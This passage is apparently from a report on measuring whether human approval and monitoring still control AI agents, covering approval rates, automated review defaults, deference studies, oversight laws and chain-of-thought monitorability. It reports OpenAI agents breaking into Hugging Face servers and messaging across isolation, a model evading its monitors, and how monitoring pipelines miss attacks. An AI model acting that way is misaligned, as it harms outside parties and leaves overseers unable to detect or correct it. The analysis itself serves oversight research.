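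Unattended time was short for most work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of minutes across about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

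Both studies cover a single provider and used an AI model to do the labelling. In the February study, Anthropic could not see what its customers did with an agent's output afterwards, so a person may have reviewed some calls that looked unsupervised. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long chains of small actions, which are typical of programming, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Unseen review would make true human control higher than the labels suggest, the mistaken "involved" labels would make it lower, and nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

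### A new default

When Anthropic ran the February study, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks something, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

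Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan had to opt in. On October 22 Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations over.

Under this setting, a classifier now approves the agent's actions, a person hears about only some of the actions it blocks, and the work continues if nobody is watching. In these sessions, the share of the agent's work that needs a person's approval therefore drops from large to almost zero.

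Less control shifted on August 14 than this suggests, because users had already given up much of it. According to Anthropic, they approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic classes 5 percent as allowing any command and another 43 percent as nearly equivalent. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, but even in the second case, about a quarter of active users had let the agent run nearly any shell command without approval.

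Anthropic's main argument for the change is an experiment in which its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. This is evidence about the quality of approval, not about how often a person must approve. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since they let its models work for longer, and it reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25 percent more code changes. The classifier may still be safer, as Anthropic claims. An organisation can make its outcomes safer and transfer decision authority in the same step, as a hospital might by letting software block dangerous drug combinations without asking a doctor, so an assessor should record both effects.

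Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to carry out a single action. Some of that gap must exist because most commands are routine. Still, one approval of a plan may preserve more human control than fifty approvals of commands, so it makes sense to count them separately. If people still approve plans in auto mode, they keep much of their influence over what the agent builds but lose the chance to catch a harmful step that the plan did not mention.

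The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

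### Other developers and other fields

OpenAI made a similar change earlier in the year, though as an option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. Of these, 9,280 took place in a sandbox, a closed-off area where Codex may work without asking. The other 720 needed access outside it, and under manual approval each would have waited for a person. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

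The approval share therefore fell from 7.2 percent of actions to 0.03 percent. Most of the 720 were probably mundane, such as requests to fetch a web page, so the drop is weak evidence about consequential decisions. But no person saw the 713 before they took effect, so people could have stopped at most three actions, however vigilant they were.

At Cursor, another maker of coding software, automated review is the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that this review blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats.

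These figures are hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found about four prompts in a typical session and ten actions per prompt, or some 40 actions per session. If Cursor's chats were that long, 7 interrupted chats in 100 would mean at least 7 interruptions in 4,000 actions, or about 18 in 10,000, which is six times OpenAI's figure. The difference might mean that Cursor's users keep more control, or only that the two companies let their agents do different things without review. A common unit, such as the number of irreversible actions per thousand that waited for a person, would remove this doubt.

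Demand for automated review will probably grow as people run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 28.6 percent of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running together at some point in a week in June. About two thirds of users at other organisations never ran two at once. If five agents each stop to ask a question every ten minutes, the person supervising them gets a question every two minutes on average. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, and those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day across parallel agents. These totals do not measure unattended time, since an agent that runs for an hour may have received ten instructions during it.

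There is much less evidence from outside software. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or on trial. Of the 60 systems with answers about human intervention, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five. The systems covered 26 fields, with finance and banking among the most common. In interviews, one team described an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians by following a fixed sequence of checks. Another team's agent only suggests actions, and engineers decide whether to carry them out.

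This is reasonable evidence that builders in 2025 deliberately limited how long agents worked without human intervention because they did not trust them to work reliably for longer. It is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Pan and colleagues recruited through industry events and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the results as estimates of how common each practice is. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 68 percent. The survey also closed in October 2025, before the new defaults. An "intervention" could be either a new instruction or a yes-or-no decision.

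*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of use going to tools that change something in the world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27 to 65 percent. Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions. Human approval matters little when an agent only reads data, so the same approval setting now matters more than it did two years ago. Software development accounted for 90 percent of tool downloads, and for most other industries no one has published an approval share.

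### Where the law requires a person

A legal duty to involve a person is harder to drop than a developer's default, which the developer can change just by announcing it in a blog post. Some laws require a person to be involved in certain decisions, but they offer less protection than their reputation suggests.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Article mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces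 in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities have some leeway.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Until the duties apply, an assessor cannot assume that a European bank or employer has built in even a way for a person to intervene. The hospital group's glove contracts will probably never fall under Article 14, because buying gloves is not a listed use.

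Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, so a human becomes involved only after the decision and only if someone asks.

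The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely", since an organisation could have a person sign whatever the system produces. European regulators hold that a token signature does not count. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That brings some agenda control within the law, but only for decisions about individuals. Article 22 does not protect a company that loses a contract because an AI system discarded its bid.

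California's rule is the most specific of the three. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that a person cannot merely approve the system's decision but must corroborate it with evidence. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* says this evidence could be performance reviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the duties of human review, notice to the worker and access to the data apply when an employer relies "primarily" on the system. A companion law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

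Requiring evidence is an improvement on requiring a signature, because a manager who has to find a reason may discover that there isn't one. But an employer could argue that its system was only one input among several, and so avoid the duty to corroborate. Under the rule, the system also still determines whom the manager examines. Suppose software monitors 1,000 warehouse workers and flags ten for dismissal. A manager who looks for evidence will probably find a late arrival or a poor review for most of the ten, but might have found the same for many of the other 990.

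None of the three laws sets a minimum share of decisions that people must make, or requires organisations to publish how often they overrule their systems. Assessors may be able to count the California notices from July 2027, when employers start telling workers that an automated system was the main basis for a dismissal. The notices will show how often managers followed the software's recommendation, but no notice is sent when a manager rejects it. Unless employers log those cases too, the refusal rate will stay unknown.

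## Measuring whether human approval still stops bad decisions

The 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code users could mean that nearly all of the agent's requests are harmless, or that users have stopped reading them. The approval threshold depends on how many bad decisions people stop, regardless of how many decisions they approve, so an assessor has to find out what people do when they are asked to approve a bad one.

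### Why people approve what they should refuse

People who approve an AI system's decisions often lack the time to check them. Suppose a system drafts 20 contracts a day, and a hospital's purchasing manager spends 15 minutes checking each one. If the system starts drafting 80 a day, she has at most six minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She must still sign every contract, but she no longer has time to call another hospital about the supplier.

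Approval requests sometimes lack the information people need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and their users' files, and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which many preferred to answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script.

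*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired user can also turn off future approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

People with enough time and information may still defer to an AI system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer when the system's answer is harder to check independently. Showing them the system's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

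### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic tested whether human approval stops dangerous commands before it made automatic review the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

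The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Habit is the most likely explanation for the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

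Testers caught very few of the commands that the check missed. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. These totals imply that the check missed 116 commands and that testers caught about 5 percent of those. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that a check found doubtful, because they would have fewer prompts to read.

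Anthropic was testing its own product, and the dangerous commands may have been the kind its check handles well. Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts do not make people behave safely, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get past the check. He also wants independent confirmation of the related claim that the product resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

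The 13.6 percent figure could be too low or too high for ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The result is strong evidence that approval can fail badly in long sessions full of harmless requests, but much weaker evidence about a manager who signs three contracts a week.

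### The effective approval rate

The effective approval rate is the share of consequential decisions that reach a person, multiplied by the share of bad ones among them that the person stops. In Anthropic's February study, a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of agents' actions. Suppose AI makes ten bad consequential decisions. If they reach a person at that rate, about seven do, and if the person stops 13.6 percent of those, that is about one (10 × 0.73 × 0.136 ≈ 0.99). The effective approval rate is then about 10 percent, although a person was involved in 73 percent of the decisions.

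The 73 percent describes the agents of Anthropic's business customers, and the 13.6 percent describes paid testers doing a coding exercise, so the example shows how the measure works and doesn't estimate the rate for any real organisation. The table shows the results for different values of both rates.

| Decisions reaching a person | Bad ones the person stops | Effective approval rate |
|---|---|---|
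| 73% | 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 4% |
| 73% | 13.6% (all testers) | 10% |
| 73% | 17% (testers early in a session) | 12% |
| 100% | 13.6% (all testers) | 14% |
| 73% | 68.5% (needed to reach the marker) | 50% |

Sending every decision to a person would raise the share of bad decisions stopped only from 10 to 14 percent. It could even lower that share, because more prompts may make people less careful. A person who saw every decision but stopped only 5 percent of the bad ones would stop less than half as many as a fresh reviewer who saw 73 percent of them.

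Multiplying the two shares assumes that bad decisions reach people as often as good ones, but a good filter sends people a larger share of the bad ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated its confidence, which could help decide whether a case should go to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases and the second only 29.6 percent, presumably because the second was better at flagging its own mistakes.

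In the example, suppose a filter sends 30 of the 100 decisions to a person, including eight of the ten bad ones. A reviewer who stops 70 percent of the bad decisions they see would stop 5.6 of the ten, above the marker of one half. A reviewer who stops 13.6 percent would stop only about one. When a filter selects decisions for review, an assessor should therefore use the share of bad decisions that reach a person instead of the share of all decisions.

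### Reading the approval log

Most organisations don't know how many of the decisions they approved were bad, so they must rely on indirect measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment, proposes several for banks. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks.

In their scheme, an agent counts as human-approved only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over its proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank must classify the agent at the next level of autonomy, even if its settings require human approval. One of their examples is a loan agent that gathers an applicant's credit history and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records. If loan officers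 click through every pause, the agent has more autonomy than the bank's policy states.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Share of proposals people refuse | Falls when the AI improves, as well as when people stop reading |
| Edit rate | Share of proposals people change before approving | Counts a corrected comma the same as a corrected price |
| Time per approval | Time between a proposal and its approval | Includes time when the reviewer was at lunch |
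| Planted-error test | Share of deliberately wrong proposals that people catch | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones |

Rejection rates, often called override rates when people are reviewing a recommendation, are the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose loan officers overrule a lending system in four cases out of 100. If the system made only four mistakes, the officers may have caught them all. But if it made 20 and the officers overruled it at random, they would have caught fewer than one on average.

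The rejection rate is even less informative when bad decisions are rare. Claude Code users reject about 30 of every 1,000 permission prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, the rejection rate would be about 3 percent whether or not users caught it.

The planted-error test avoids this problem because the assessor knows how many bad proposals there were. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers harmless proposals that contain material mistakes, and intercepting the proposals before they take effect. At the hospital group, these could be glove contracts with the wrong price or delivery address.

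The test needs enough planted errors to show whether the manager's catch rate is below the marker of one half. If she catches six out of 20, her true rate could be between about 10 and 50 percent, which is too wide a range to tell. If she catches 30 out of 100, the range is about 21 to 39 percent, which is clearly below the marker. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, which could improve oversight but make their ordinary performance look better than it is.

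### Deference to advice

The clearest evidence of people accepting wrong advice comes from medicine, partly because experimenters can know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

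When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A radiologist reviewed every case, yet all three groups corrected fewer than half of the errors. The figures may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, since they could reject one and still choose another wrong rating. The experiment was small, and the suggestions were wrong unusually often.

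Average accuracy would hide much of this deference. If only 3 percent of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 78 percent of all mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7 percent when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no problem, although its junior staff missed four out of five of the system's errors.

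Other medical studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The factor probably refers to odds, since a probability above one in ten cannot rise tenfold. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

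But doctors do not always defer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. Presumably some doctors ignored good advice. An assessor should therefore count mistaken refusals as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would be useless despite stopping every bad decision.

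Part of the problem may be willingness rather than ability. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, but they almost stopped doing so once they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given the AI's wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. A purchasing manager who would have to explain a bad contract might therefore read more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

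Private decisions usually have no second reviewer or approval log. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were handing their judgement to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

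In the flagged conversations, users mostly asked for directions and accepted them, and few pushed back. About 270 conversations, or roughly 0.018 percent of the total, showed signs that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude. The low rates are mildly reassuring about individuals, but they do not show how a loan officer or a nurse treats a recommendation at work.

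### Whether people check one another any better

Interpreting a low catch rate requires a baseline from before AI. Software companies provide a useful one because programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored.

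The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Suppose the company had made 100 changes a month at the start. People would have reviewed 89 of them, 39 with a comment, and left 11 unreviewed. At 310 changes a month, they would review about 211, comment on 65 and leave 99 unreviewed. People would review and comment on more changes in total, but the number that no person looked at would grow ninefold.

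People approved about half of all changes without comment throughout the period, including when they still wrote nearly all the code themselves. A reviewer may approve silently after a careful reading, but an inattentive reviewer would do the same. Human review of human work was therefore not an especially demanding standard.

Reviewers also didn't seem to go easier on AI. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval or closure. This suggests that the loss of review came mainly from the volume of changes and the company's decision to let changes bypass human reviewers.

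Studies of open-source projects support this explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research code, the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who ran many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one analysis in which many AI-written changes received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

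None of these studies measured how many errors reviewers caught. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but its measures could have missed slower damage. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether people review AI and human work differently, because every tester reviewed an AI agent's commands. A better test would plant the same errors in two sets of proposals and tell reviewers that a colleague wrote one set and an AI system wrote the other.

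### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

Rejection rates and planted errors measure only how reviewers handle the options they see. If AI chooses those options (agenda control), its worst decisions may be to discard good ones before review.

Suppose 400 people apply for nursing jobs at the hospital group, and an AI system shortlists ten. A manager interviews all ten and turns down eight, and her 80 percent rejection rate makes her look like a demanding reviewer. But no person decided to reject the other 390 applicants. If 20 of them were better than the two she hired, she could not have corrected those mistakes, however careful she was.

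An assessor could test the shortlist by adding ten randomly chosen rejected applications to the manager's pile without telling her which ones they are. If she ranks them as highly as the system's ten, the system is excluding people for reasons she doesn't share. If she puts them all at the bottom, the system is probably applying her standards. One vacancy would prove little, but 20 would give 200 rejected applications to compare.

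The same test would suit other jobs where AI sorts cases. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that monitors financial trades for suspicious activity, closes low-scoring alerts itself and sends unusual ones to a person. Reopening a random sample of the closed alerts would show what people are missing. Coding agents also influence what people review, because they decide when to ask for clarification. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it, so users' attention depended partly on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

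### Fewer accidents and less authority

Bad outcomes can become rarer while people lose authority over decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the automated check let through 11. Replacing the testers with the check would prevent most of the damage, but people would go from refusing about 14 commands to refusing almost none.

Records of real use show a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent with automatic review. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled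 between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

On one reading, people gave up very little. A developer is more likely to keep her database if she uses the check than if she approves commands herself while tired. If she was stopping only 14 percent of dangerous commands, her approval was already far below the marker of one half. She can also still choose whether to use the check and add her own rules about what it must never allow, which is a more useful kind of control.

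On the other reading, the change matters because the check's maker now mostly decides what counts as dangerous. The testers rarely refused, but each of the 1,053 could do so for their own reasons. When one company supplies both the agent and the check, a mistake in the check can affect all its customers at once. Gradual disempowerment could advance through steps like this, each of which improves results and gives people fewer chances to refuse.

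The first reading is more convincing where almost everyone agrees on what a bad decision is, as with deleting a database. The second is stronger where people often disagree, such as over whom to hire or which patient to treat first, because a check that blocks the "wrong" choice settles the disagreement for them. An assessor should therefore report both the share of bad decisions that anyone or anything stops and the share that people stop. In Anthropic's experiment, both shares are 13.6 percent under manual approval. Under the automated check, the total share stopped rises to 89 percent, while the share that people stop falls to nearly zero.

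## Measuring whether overseers can follow what AI does

People who let an automated check approve an AI agent's actions can keep some control by watching the agent and stepping in. They have to find out what it did, and understand it, while they can still undo it. An organisation crosses the opacity threshold when its overseers fail to do this in most consequential cases.

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing system signs 4,000 contracts in a year, and one of them is for gloves that tear. The manager might read that contract and not understand why the system chose the supplier. She might never open it, because 4,000 contracts a year is about 16 every working day. Or a nurse might complain to the warehouse, which sends a new box and never tells the manager. Each problem needs its own measure, because fixing one does little for the others. A clearer explanation doesn't help if nobody opens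 the contract, and extra readers don't help if the warehouse doesn't pass on complaints.

| Why overseers lose track | Measure |
|---|---|
| They cannot read the system's reasons | Monitorability: how well a monitor can judge the system's behaviour from its written reasoning |
| There is too much activity to read | Examined share: the share of consequential activity that any person looks at |
| Nobody tells the people responsible | Detection lag: the time between an AI system's action and the moment its overseers know of it |
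| AI does the watching | AI-dependent share: the share of oversight that people could not carry out without AI |

The last measure is necessary because an organisation could improve all the others by handing the watching to AI.

### Reading a model's reasons

Nobody can yet translate most of a language model's internal calculations into reasons a person would recognise. But the leading models write working notes, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. These notes help overseers because a long task is hard to complete without writing down some of the steps, so a plan to do something forbidden will often appear in the notes before the model acts on it.

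In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. A log of network traffic would show only that the agents contacted an outside company. The agents' notes, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also show how they judged the attack. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

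To measure monitorability, a developer collects runs in which it already knows whether the model misbehaved and gives the model's notes to a monitor, usually another AI model. It then counts how many bad runs the monitor catches and how many clean ones it flags by mistake. Suppose there are 100 bad runs and 10,000 clean ones. A monitor that catches 90 bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones produces 190 flags. If the notes become less informative and the monitor catches only 50 bad runs, with the same number of false flags, it produces 150. A reviewer who sees only the flags might conclude that the model had improved.

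OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability on September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its notes than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI describes the decrease as "substantial" in the longer safety document published with the model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

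OpenAI notes that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. It also found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

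That comparison is hard to interpret if the flags depended partly on the models' notes. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If the monitor flagged Astra in 40 tasks, Astra might have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor catching 80 percent, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching 40 percent. Better behaviour probably explains most of the drop in flags, because OpenAI also reports fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests, where a grader can look at what the model did. Still, anyone comparing two models by their flags should first adjust for how readable each model's notes are.

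The way developers build models may make this harder. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that OpenAI's use of "looped transformers" alarmed safety experts. This design passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

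Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Without a standard, a company that keeps its models readable bears the cost alone if a less readable design is cheaper to run.

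Readable reasoning matters most where results come late or people cannot reverse them. Managers judge employees by results without reading their minds, and they could sometimes judge AI the same way. In the glove contract, the manager can see that the gloves tear without reading the system's notes. But in Christiano's sudden breakdown, a system that seeks influence behaves well until the crisis, so overseers can't detect the problem from its results in time.

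### More than people can read

Readable notes help only if someone reads them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators examine its agents' records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They exchanged nearly all of them within about five days, at a rate of almost ten a minute. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack.

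Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. If all three had done nothing but read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators struggled to check that too.

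In ordinary operation, no company plans to have people read everything. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how AI companies watch the agents they use internally. AI monitors review transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones. Later filters may discard some flags, and people judge the rest.

Companies test their monitors with staged attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things an agent might do. Suppose the monitors cover 90 percent of activity and flag 80 percent of the staged attacks they see. Filters then pass half of the flagged attacks to human reviewers, who recognise 70 percent of them. The reviewers would catch only about 25 percent of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), but a company that published only the monitors' score could truthfully report 80 percent.

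GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and neither has published enough for an outsider to do the calculation. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to report the missing figures, including the share of output that they monitor.

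No developer appears to publish the share of activity that people read. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed 68 percent of code changes in April 2026, but the share may be far lower where AI produces conversations or long transcripts. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondhand account of a report by Anthropic, describes an extreme example in which a filter for biological risks failed to run on one stream of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The stream held 133 million conversations, involving about 50,000 people. Anthropic later had one of its models scan the conversations it had kept, and staff read 62 that the model had flagged, or about one in every two million in the stream. They found no help that an attacker could have used.

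Reading 62 conversations may have been plenty if the model's scan was good, but if the scan missed something, nobody was likely to find out. The share of conversations examined would be the same in both cases, so an assessor should report it together with the results of staged attacks.

Reading a random sample of transcripts also helps, but it mainly reveals common problems. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 randomly chosen transcripts, the true rate of bad ones is probably below 1 percent. But if one transcript in 10,000 records something disastrous, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including one, so people still depend on monitors to find rare disasters.

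Overseers outside the AI companies probably see less. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* argues that banks and health-care providers are deploying agents in critical functions without the monitoring systems regulators assume they have. If so, the hospital group may have no flags to read.

### When the people responsible do not know

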